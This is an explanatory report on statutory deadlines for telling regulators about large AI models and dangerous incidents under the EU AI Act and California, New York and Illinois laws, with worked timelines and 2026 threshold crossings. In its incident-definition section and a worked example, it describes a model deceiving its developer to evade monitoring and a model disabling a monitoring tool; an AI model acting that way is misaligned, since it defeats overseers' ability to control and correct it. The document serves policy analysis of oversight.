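# Legal deadlines for telling regulators that an AI model has crossed a risk threshold

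## The notification laws and the deadlines they set

Four laws set deadlines by which an AI developer must tell a public authority that it has built a very large model, or that something dangerous has happened involving one. They are the European Union's AI Act and three US state statutes: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The EU and California laws already apply, and the other two start on 1 January 2027. A US presidential order imposed an earlier set of duties from October 2023 to January 2025.

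In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature justifies prompt reporting as a way to help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" in a model that may threaten the public. How well the deadlines serve that purpose depends on the reporting lag, which is the total time between an event or capability arising inside a company and the authority learning of it. The number of days set by the statute is only part of that lag, and can be the smaller part.

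### Training, internal use and release

An AI model covered by these laws is a huge file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the model produces useful text, code or other output. The developer first trains the model on an enormous body of data, then refines it through fine-tuning (more training on selected examples) or reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever scored well.

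Staff can start using a model inside the company once it works, and sometimes before training has finished. This internal use can include writing code, running experiments or helping to build the model's successor. Release, which means giving outsiders access, may come months later, and some models are never released.

In the three states, "deploying" a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A limited release to a few outside customers therefore counts as deployment, but a test by a hired evaluator doesn't. The nearest EU term is placing a model on the market. In the annotated copy of the AI Act that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute maintains, the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or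 prototyping before placing them on the market.

State duties can start well before release. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it begins training a model it intends to take past the size threshold, and incident-report forms must include a field for whether the incident arose from internal use. The EU position is less clear because the Act can require notice of a model still in training, yet its definition excludes some models that have not been placed on the market.

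### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

To decide which models to cover, legislators in Brussels and in the states chose the same yardstick: training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. (It is a count, not a speed. FLOPS with a capital S usually means operations *per second*, and even CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a useful comparison of these laws from a Washington think tank, mixes the two up.)

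A common rule of thumb puts the total at about six operations per weight for each token of training data, a token being a word or a piece of one:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Training a model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens of data thus takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or roughly 10^26. Suppose the developer has 50,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion useful operations a second. The training run would pass 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, in just under six days. It would pass 10^26, the threshold in the states, about seven weeks later, after about 58 days of training.

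Legislators worry about capability, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and the test results can be disputed afterwards. Compute is a useful substitute because more of it has tended to produce more capable models, and because developers have to budget for it. *Recital 112* of the AI Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, explains that providers can often give notice early because training takes considerable planning, including allocating computing resources up front. California applies similar reasoning to future revisions. Its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders could check the answer.

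Training compute is still a rough measure of a model's ability. Better training methods extract more ability from the same number of operations, and a finished model can improve when it gets new tools or more computing time per answer. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists new tools and added computing time among the grounds for a developer to revise its risk report. The state statutes partly address the problem by adding later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the total, so a model can cross 10^26 operations long after its first training run ended. The EU's remedy is broader because the European Commission can designate a model as risky whatever its compute, on criteria such as evaluation results or the number of users. No state agency has an equivalent power over an individual model.

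### Whom each law covers, and from when

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Department of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing or planning to develop models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to CSIS, the order inspired the high compute thresholds in later US bills.

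The **EU AI Act** regulates AI generally and has a chapter on general-purpose models. It applies to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The notification duties cover systemic-risk models, meaning those with high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Companies notify the European Commission, mostly through its AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

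The EU's deadlines come from the binding Act and a voluntary Code of Practice. The Act sets the two-week limit for notifying the Commission of a large model, and the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 52* shows that the July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, left it unchanged. For serious incidents (the EU's term for harmful events that a developer must report), the Act requires a report "without undue delay", and the Code sets the specific numbers of days. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the Code's safety chapter. Companies that declined to sign, such as Meta, must show the Commission that they comply with the Act by some other adequate means.

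**California's SB 53**, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It places further duties on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

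Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original **RAISE Act** on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repealed and replaced the act's operative article, so commentary on the 2025 version may be out of date. The new text uses California's thresholds, covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Reports go to a dedicated office within the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers.

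Governor JB Pritzker signed **Illinois's SB 315** in early July 2026. It also uses California's thresholds. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, incident reports go to two recipients, the state Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor do not begin until 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that California and New York have no equivalent audit requirement.

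The thresholds are easy to misapply. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations must report incidents to the states, but it does not have to send them periodic summaries of internal risk. A much larger company whose largest model used 5 × 10^25 operations does not have to report to the states, though it must notify the Commission if it sells that model in Europe. Because the revenue test is based on the previous calendar year, a frontier developer that first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes a large one on 1 January 2027. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), only a few companies currently meet both state thresholds, although the number could grow quickly before 2030.

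The state laws may change. A federal executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in August 2026 KPMG considered it unclear whether the task force would target these three.

### The five parts of a notification duty

Every notification duty has an event that triggers it, a point from which time runs, a time limit, a recipient and required content. Illinois sets out all five in a single subsection. The trigger is a critical safety incident. The developer must report it to the emergency agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it has occurred. The report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short, plain description.

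"Critical safety incident" has the same four-part definition in all three states, and it rests on another term, catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The four reportable kinds are:

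- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

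Only the last of these can occur without anyone coming to harm. The list does not include a model simply becoming dangerous. Large frontier developers must define capability thresholds, or levels of ability that could pose a catastrophic risk, in their safety frameworks, but none of the three states sets a deadline in hours or days for reporting that a model has crossed one. The authority would ordinarily learn of it from a periodic summary or from the public report that accompanies a release.

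Starting points deserve as much attention as lengths, because the longest possible lag for a punctual developer is a sum:

reporting lag = time from event to starting point + length of the deadline

Suppose a model in internal use disables a monitoring tool on 1 March, in a way that meets the fourth definition. Staff notice on 10 April and immediately understand what happened. California's 15-day deadline falls on 25 April, 55 days after the event, and Illinois's 72-hour deadline falls on 13 April, 43 days after it. Illinois's deadline is one-fifth as long as California's, but the total delay is less than a quarter shorter because neither statute limits the 40 days before staff noticed. The EU's two-week period instead starts when the model meets the condition, or earlier if the provider already knows that it will, so the notice can be due before the threshold is crossed.

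The recipient can vary within one law. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the states require disclosure within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, which may be the police rather than the agency that handles AI reports. The short deadlines are workable partly because the first report can omit details. The states allow amended reports later, and the Code leaves the root-cause analysis out of the initial filing.

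### The deadlines in one table

The table covers notices about models and incidents, and periodic filings from which an authority might learn of a risk. In the EU rows, "awareness" means knowing that the model was involved in the incident.

| Law | Trigger | Starting point | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order (revoked) | Developing or planning a model above 10^26 operations | None tied to a single event | Continuing reports |
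| EU AI Act | Model meets the systemic-risk condition (presumed above 10^25 FLOP) | Condition met, or known in advance | Without delay, at most 2 weeks |
| EU Code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Awareness | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | Awareness | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death of a person | Awareness | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights law | Awareness | 15 days |
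| EU Code | Serious incident still unresolved | Initial report | At least every 4 weeks |
| EU Code | Final incident report | Resolution of the incident | 60 days |
| EU Code | Model report for a new model | Placing on the market | By that date; up to 15 business days later with an interim report and the AI Office's acceptance of good faith |
| EU Code | Updated model report | Internal approval of the update | 5 business days, with the same possible extension |
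| EU Code | Periodic update for a developer's most capable models on the market | Previous report | At least every 6 months, with exceptions |
| California | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days |
| New York | Critical safety incident | Determination, or facts supporting reasonable belief | 72 hours |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | Facts supporting reasonable belief | 72 hours |
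| All three states | Incident posing imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery of that risk | 24 hours |
| All three states | Summary of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use (large developers) | Recurring | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule |
| All three states | Public report on a new or substantially modified model | Deployment | Before or at the same time |
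| New York | Disclosure statement (large developers) | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | Beforehand; renewal every 2 years, or sooner after a change of ownership or material facts |
| Illinois | Disclosure statement (large developers) | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | Beforehand; renewal every year, or sooner after a change of ownership or material facts |
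| Illinois, from 2028 | Redacted report of the annual audit (large developers) | Receipt of the auditor's report | 30 days |

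## Identifying the reportable event: compute, incident or capability

Before working out a date, a compliance officer has to decide whether a reportable event has happened, which depends on the trigger legislators chose. A compute trigger applies when training passes a set number of operations. An incident trigger applies when something has gone wrong, such as a developer losing control of a model. A capability trigger applies when testing shows that a model can do something dangerous, even if it has never done so outside a test.

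A regulator notified that a model has crossed a compute threshold learns only that a company has built, or is about to build, a model in the largest class. An incident report describes a real event, but often one that has already hurt someone. A capability finding is closest to what the regulator is worried about, but it exists only if the developer ran the right test, and the developer also set the pass mark.

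| Trigger | Predictability | Ease of checking | Scope for avoidance | Notice before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | High, because the developer plans the training run | Fair: chips, power and cloud bills leave records | Train more efficiently, or move computing to run time | Yes, sometimes before training starts |
| Incident | Low | Good if outsiders suffer harm, poor if it stays inside the company | Monitor less, or read the definition narrowly | Seldom |
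| Capability finding | Moderate: earlier models give warning signs | Poor without access to the model | Set the threshold high, word it loosely or test late | Yes, if the developer tests early |

### The argument over compute

Governor Gavin Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models after he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024. The group noted that thresholds differ in how early a developer can tell whether a model crosses them, how easy they are to measure, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Developers can determine compute early and measure it easily, and outsiders can verify it reasonably well. A run of 10^26 operations occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks, and an investigator could check the invoices for that usage.

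Even so, the group's endorsement was lukewarm. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, quotes the group's conclusion that compute thresholds "may function best when used as an initial filter". On this view, compute is an easy way to find the companies that deserve a closer look, but that closer look has to rely on something else.

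Critics reply that a compute threshold misses some dangerous models and will miss more each year. Suppose that training a model to a dangerous level of skill takes 4 × 10^26 operations in 2026, and that better methods halve the figure annually. By 2028 it takes 10^26, which no longer exceeds the threshold in the state laws. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and would still cover such a model until 2032. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted that the compute needed for a catastrophic model may fall, and Newsom's veto message had warned that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones.

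Thresholds based on training compute also miss the computation done at run time. Producing text takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, so a model with one trillion weights uses about 2 × 10^16 operations on a 10,000-token answer. Making 1,000 attempts and keeping the best uses about 2 × 10^19. The extra attempts may turn a failed cyberattack into a working one.

Industry groups used similar arguments against SB 53. The Assembly's floor analysis of the 2 September text, *SB 53* (2025), reproduces a letter from the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, asking for a threshold based on capabilities, deployment context and uses. The group objected to a $100 million test of computing cost, although by then the bill's threshold was set in operations, not dollars. The floor analysis of the 5 September text, also titled *SB 53* (2025), reproduces a letter in which CalChamber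 and two other trade associations cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small firms can build powerful models. They were objecting to the revenue test, but the example also bears on compute thresholds because small firms are likely to have less computing power.

These objections weaken the case for using compute to measure danger more than the case for using it as a filter. If the filter catches a harmless large model, the developer only has to file a form. Missing a dangerous small model is worse, because the regulator receives no notice and has no reason to ask for one. A compute notice also cannot distinguish between models within the largest class. OpenAI rated its GPT-5.6 Sol model "High" for cyber capability and its successor Astra "Critical", the level above. If both passed 10^26 operations, a notice giving only that fact would have been the same for both.

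### What incidents reveal, and when

Reporting an incident doesn't require a forecast or a theory about which measurements can be used to predict danger. An incident report gives the regulator the date, the model involved and a description of what went wrong, and the regulator can then ask other developers whether they have seen the same thing.

Incident triggers can delay reporting, and late changes to SB 53 made this drawback worse. The July 2025 draft counted any unauthorized access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident. Under the enacted law, theft qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. If thieves copy a model in March and someone uses it in a lethal attack in September, the theft becomes reportable only in September. The EU's Code is stricter here, with a five-day limit for reporting serious security breaches, including theft of weights.

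Checking is difficult too, because much of the evidence is on the developer's own servers. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a memo by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcing the California law would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This is an opponent's description, but it fits events that harm nobody outside the company. A developer that monitors its models poorly will also discover fewer incidents, and California's deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident.

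### Capability findings and who sets the bar

OpenAI's testing of Astra shows how much work a capability finding can take. The company sets its capability thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

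OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Staff were concerned that the model might have seen the answers during training, so they built a new test from 20 serious and more recent flaws in V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through the defenses of both.

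None of this was visible in a compute figure. People without access to the unreleased model couldn't have seen it either, which weakens one of the California committee's arguments for thresholds, the argument that outside experts could test models against them and verify what developers report. Outside experts can do this only after release, unless the developer gives them access earlier.

The wording also leaves room for judgment about how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened" one must be. A company that had to report every crossing would have a reason to interpret these terms in its own favor, raise the threshold or delay the test. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, acknowledged in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) that under the bill developers "will be defining their own safety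 protocols" and would then have to follow them.

California's SB 53 limits this kind of gaming. It requires large frontier developers to comply with their published frameworks, publish any material change with a justification within 30 days, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But it does not require them to set a threshold at any particular level or run a test by any particular date.

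### Whether any law sets a deadline for a crossing

None of the four laws sets a fixed deadline for reporting that a model has crossed a capability threshold in its developer's safety framework. The revoked US order had no such deadline either.

The EU comes closest to a deadline triggered by a capability. Read literally, the AI Act's two-week duty to notify applies to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This definition depends on general ability relative to other models, so a model can meet it without being able to do anything in particular that is dangerous. In practice, the duty is mostly triggered by the presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. A company that has already notified the Commission about a model owes no second two-week notice when later tests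 show that the model can help design a pathogen.

Such a finding might oblige a signatory of the EU's Code to update its report on a model. The company must send the update within five business days of approving the new text, not within five business days of the test result.

State authorities have to rely on periodic summaries and release reports. In California, a large developer's release report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The developer may redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity or public safety, and a finding about a model's hacking ability could involve all three.

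### The trigger that California dropped

California nearly adopted a deadline of this kind. In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener agreed to committee amendments to his bill, SB 53, that added a fifth kind of critical safety incident, "Attaining a dangerous capability or catastrophic risk threshold" for the first time, as defined in the developer's own safety protocol. The developer would have had 15 days from discovery to tell the Attorney General, then the recipient of incident reports. A separate amendment would have required the developer to disclose, in its public report at release, whether the model had reached a threshold and what the company had done about it.

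The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection based its case for the amendment on the companies' own documents. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an "early warning" threshold for cyberattacks, meaning that a revision might reach the critical level within months. OpenAI had written that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Developers were already measuring their models against thresholds and expecting to cross them, and the amendment would have required them to report a crossing by a deadline.

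The committee approved the amended bill without a dissenting vote on 16 July. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists three later rounds of changes, on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September.

The trigger was gone by the last of these. The floor analysis of the 2 September text still said that developers must disclose when their models exceed thresholds, but it was describing the public documents and did not mention the 15-day report. For a second hearing on 11 September, the committee published a new analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which lists only the four kinds of incident that became law. The public disclosure had shrunk as well, to a summary of the risk assessments and their results. (The floor analysis of the 5 September text still has release reports describing whether a model attained a threshold. The enacted law contains no such requirement.)

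It is unclear who asked for the trigger to be removed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 ways the bill had been narrowed to address opposition, and the trigger's removal is not among them. Two entries are related: one limits certain incidents to those that actually cause harm, and another incorporates "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. Wiener told the September hearing that the floor amendments followed intensive work with stakeholders "including the administration", according to a transcript from the news organization CalMatters. The trigger was probably removed during those negotiations, seven weeks or less after it entered the bill. Newsom signed the law on 29 September.

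### Two crossings in 2026

Within little more than a year of that change, two companies announced that they had crossed thresholds of their own.

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. On 7 August it told a news outlet first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and then published a statement. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives transparency with the public and with "the safety and security communities" as the reason for the announcement. It says the company will test the model with government agencies as partners, but it mentions no filing with a regulator.

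OpenAI may have told officials about the finding privately, but no notification law set a deadline for doing so. The finding was not a critical safety incident because it did not involve harm or a model deceiving its developer. Axios reported that the company's own framework did require it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

Some coverage also overstated the August statement. In Fortune's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote that Astra had "hit" the threshold, but OpenAI did not confirm this until 1 September. It released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). An authority that relied on the report due at release could have waited until 3 September, 28 days after the company reached its first conclusion. A periodic summary might have come sooner, depending on the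 schedule.

The trigger California dropped might have helped, but the deadline would have depended on what "attaining" a threshold means. If it includes being unable to rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, the 15 days would have ended on 21 August, well before release. If it requires a firm finding, and OpenAI reached that finding on 1 September, the 15 days would have ended on 16 September, when customers had already had the model for nearly two weeks.

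On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1 filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Companies file an S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, so the formal audience was the commission and prospective investors, although anyone can read the filing. Securities law requires an S-1 to disclose facts that matter to investors, but the timing depends on the share sale, not on when the company crossed the threshold. No AI law set a deadline for the disclosure. Anthropic may also have covered the subject in a confidential summary to California's emergency office.

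The dropped trigger would have fitted this case badly. Anthropic's threshold applies if the acceleration is either observed or expected, and the company based its finding on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models", which is hard to call "attaining" a threshold. The July draft also defined dangerous capabilities as expert help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, serious crimes and evading control. The drafters plainly had thresholds like Astra's in mind, since they listed cyberattacks. But they didn't list faster AI research, so Anthropic could reasonably have argued that it had nothing to report.

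## Notifying the European Commission within two weeks

Of the four laws, only the AI Act sets a number of days for telling an authority that a model has passed a compute threshold. Article 51 defines systemic-risk models, and Article 52 sets out the resulting duties of the Commission and the provider (the company that places the model on the market under its own name).

Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

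The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) read the duty to notify more narrowly. Until the Commission adopts other benchmarks, only passing 10^25 FLOP or heavily modifying another company's systemic-risk model triggers it. On this reading, a provider whose 6 × 10^24 FLOP model matched the best in the world would not have to notify the Commission within two weeks, though it would still have to manage the model's risks like those of any other systemic-risk model. The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

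### Counting the operations

The count includes more than the main training run. Recital 111 of the Act includes activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training (the first, largest run), fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material that a model produced). The European Commission says more generally that providers should count all computing that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the computing used to generate all 100.

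Suppose a company budgets about 1.3 × 10^25 operations for a new model.

| Item | Operations | Counts toward the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.0 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | 1.2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Experiments that only taught the staff something | 2.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | 0.3 × 10^24 | No |
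| Training a separate model to score answers | 0.2 × 10^24 | No |

The counted items add up to 1.07 × 10^25, so the company must notify the Commission. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended counting pre-training alone, because research linking compute to capability relies on the pre-training figure and because companies would otherwise have to measure again after each round of fine-tuning. Under that approach, the company would not have to notify. The EU's rule is more work to apply, but it covers models that gain much of their ability after pre-training.

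Providers may estimate the total from the model's design, using the six-operations rule of thumb, or from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × average utilization

Low-precision arithmetic counts the same as high-precision arithmetic, although it costs less. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgment. A company could therefore estimate 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The guidelines don't say whether a provider with an estimate this close to the threshold should notify the Commission anyway.

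Distillation leaves a larger gap. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a bigger one, and the guidelines leave the bigger model's training out of the count. A company could spend 5 × 10^26 operations on a parent model and 3 × 10^24 on a distilled copy, counting any private data the parent wrote for it. The copy needs no notice, even if it keeps much of the parent's ability. (Whether the parent needs one if it never leaves the company is a harder question about the Act's scope.)

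### When a provider knows

Under Article 52, as published by the European Commission, the provider must notify the Commission "without delay" and at most two weeks after the requirement is met "or it becomes known that it will be met". A provider that has its figures ready on the first day therefore has little excuse for waiting until the fourteenth.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, notice may be due before training ends if the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to pass the threshold. Following the reasoning of Recital 112, the Commission says providers should estimate the total number of operations before pre-training starts. If the estimate is above 10^25, they should notify within two weeks. If it is below, they should keep monitoring actual and expected compute use. A company that planned for 9 × 10^24 operations might decide in week six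 to add enough reinforcement learning to pass the threshold, and the two weeks would then run from that decision.

The European Commission gave the same reading in 2026 in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which says providers must notify when they know they are *developing* one of the most advanced models.

A provider could dispute this, since "known that it will be met" is stricter than "reasonably likely". That objection would be weak if the company had reserved chips for a training run at three times the threshold, but stronger if it had only a provisional plan for a run just above it, at 1.05 × 10^25 floating-point operations.

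The guidelines also leave some room for delay, because they require an estimate before the run but don't say how long before. A company that first made its estimate the day before training might claim it had until day 13 of the run. The Commission could answer that the company knew the total, or could easily have worked it out, when it reserved the chips.

### How cluster size changes the timing

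The guidelines list the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 chip as 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilization, a cluster of 20,000 H100s performs about 8 × 10^18 useful operations per second and reaches 10^25 operations in about 14.5 days. A cluster of 500,000 performs about 2 × 10^20 per second and reaches 10^25 in about 14 hours.

Now suppose the Act had no words about future crossings, and the two weeks always ran from the moment the model passed the threshold.

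| Useful operations per second | Planned run | Length of run | Threshold crossed | Notice due | Training done by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^25 | 28.9 days | Day 14.5 | Day 28.5 | 98% |
| 2 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^26 | 11.6 days | Hour 14 | Day 14.6 | All of it, three days earlier |
| 2 × 10^20 | 10^27 | 57.9 days | Hour 14 | Day 14.6 | 25% |

In the first two cases, the Commission might not learn of the model until training was over or nearly over. In the third, it would find out with three-quarters of the run left, but by then the cluster would have performed 25 times the threshold number of operations.

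Under the actual wording, if each company reserves its chips and estimates the total 60 days before training, each notice is due 46 days before training starts, which is 60 to 75 days earlier than in the table. The gain equals the time between the estimate and the crossing, so it depends mostly on how far ahead the company plans. On the large cluster, the crossing happens on the first day of training, so it gives almost no separate warning.

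### What the notice contains

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a notice can be very short. The Commission asks for the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and an explanation of how the provider reached that estimate, including any approximations. The guidelines don't list test results, a training schedule or a release date among the items to include. Providers send the notice through EU SEND, a secure document platform.

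The AI Office says it encourages informal cooperation during training and expects proactive reporting. These might supply the missing details, but neither has a deadline in days.

The Commission also treats everything that the provider builds on one large pre-training run as the same model, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and new versions, whether before or after release. A company that has already notified the Commission of the model therefore does not have to notify it again about such a new version, however much more capable it is.

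Providers that were training or planning a systemic-risk model on 2 August 2025, for later release, had two weeks from that date to notify the Commission. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. The guidelines apply this extension to the model's whole life, so new versions built on an old pre-training run appear to share it.

### Arguing that a model is an exception

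A provider whose model passes the threshold can argue in the same notice that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The natural argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider and asks whether the evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption of systemic risk into question.

The evidence can include benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts of them. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, size, training data, expected tools and other features that affect its abilities. The first notice may therefore be fuller when a provider considers its model mediocre than when it expects the model to lead the world.

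Early notice makes the provider's case harder to prepare. Article 52 allows the provider to present its case "with its notification", which can be due before the model exists, so the provider may have to rely on predictions. The Act's separate reassessment procedure covers models that the Commission designated on its own judgment, not those that entered the class through the provider's notice.

Some of these arguments may become stronger over time, because the guidelines treat "most advanced" as a moving standard and take into account how far a model exceeds 10^25. A company training at 1.2 × 10^25 while its rivals train at 10^27 has a plausible case. But a provider can't avoid the classification by promising safeguards such as filtering dangerous answers, because the Commission considers that the underlying risk remains.

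Article 52 gives the Commission no deadline for deciding on a provider's argument, and the provider's duties continue in the meantime. Before rejecting the argument, the Commission must send a draft decision and let the provider respond. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts the argument, they end when the provider hears of the decision. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially, or if it learns that its original information was seriously incomplete or wrong.

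### Designation by the Commission

If the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model that the provider should have reported, it can itself designate the model as posing systemic risk. The provider's duties then date back to when the model met the condition, and the Commission may impose a fine.

Finding such a model may be difficult. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses the problem of verifying training runs, including undeclared ones. The Commission can ask companies for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. The office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that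 build on others' models.

The Commission may designate a model below 10^25 FLOP on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. The provider's duties then start only when it learns of the decision, because it had no threshold to monitor. The Commission could designate the distilled model described earlier this way, but only after someone had recognized what the model could do.

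A provider that disagrees with this kind of designation must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give detailed new reasons that arose after the decision. If the designation were made on 1 March 2027, the provider could ask on 1 September at the earliest. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

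Many companies fine-tune models that they didn't train, and the Act doesn't specify when one of them becomes a provider. The European Commission suggests that a company does so when its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too, and the modifier must send its own notice.

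Suppose the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train. A modifier that knows this figure becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of that amount, or 2 × 10^25. If it doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A modifier that fine-tuned the model with 5 × 10^24 operations would therefore have to notify the Commission only if it lacked the figure. The original developer could spare its customers this filing by disclosing the figure to them, though it may regard it as a trade secret.

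Few modifications were that large in 2025, and the guidelines describe the test as mainly forward-looking. The test measures the computing power used for a modification rather than its effect, so a modifier could remove a model's safeguards with a little fine-tuning and not have to notify the Commission. But the guidelines call the one-third figure "indicative", and the underlying question is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore treat a small but dangerous modification differently.

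(Anyone checking the guidelines should note a numbering error. They refer several times to a modification threshold in paragraph 60, but the threshold is in paragraph 63.)

### What the public can see

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, 16 months after the duty to notify took effect, it appears not to have published one. Its statement on enforcement powers says only that the AI Office has received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. The statement doesn't name any models or say how many notices the AI Office received or how many arrived on time.

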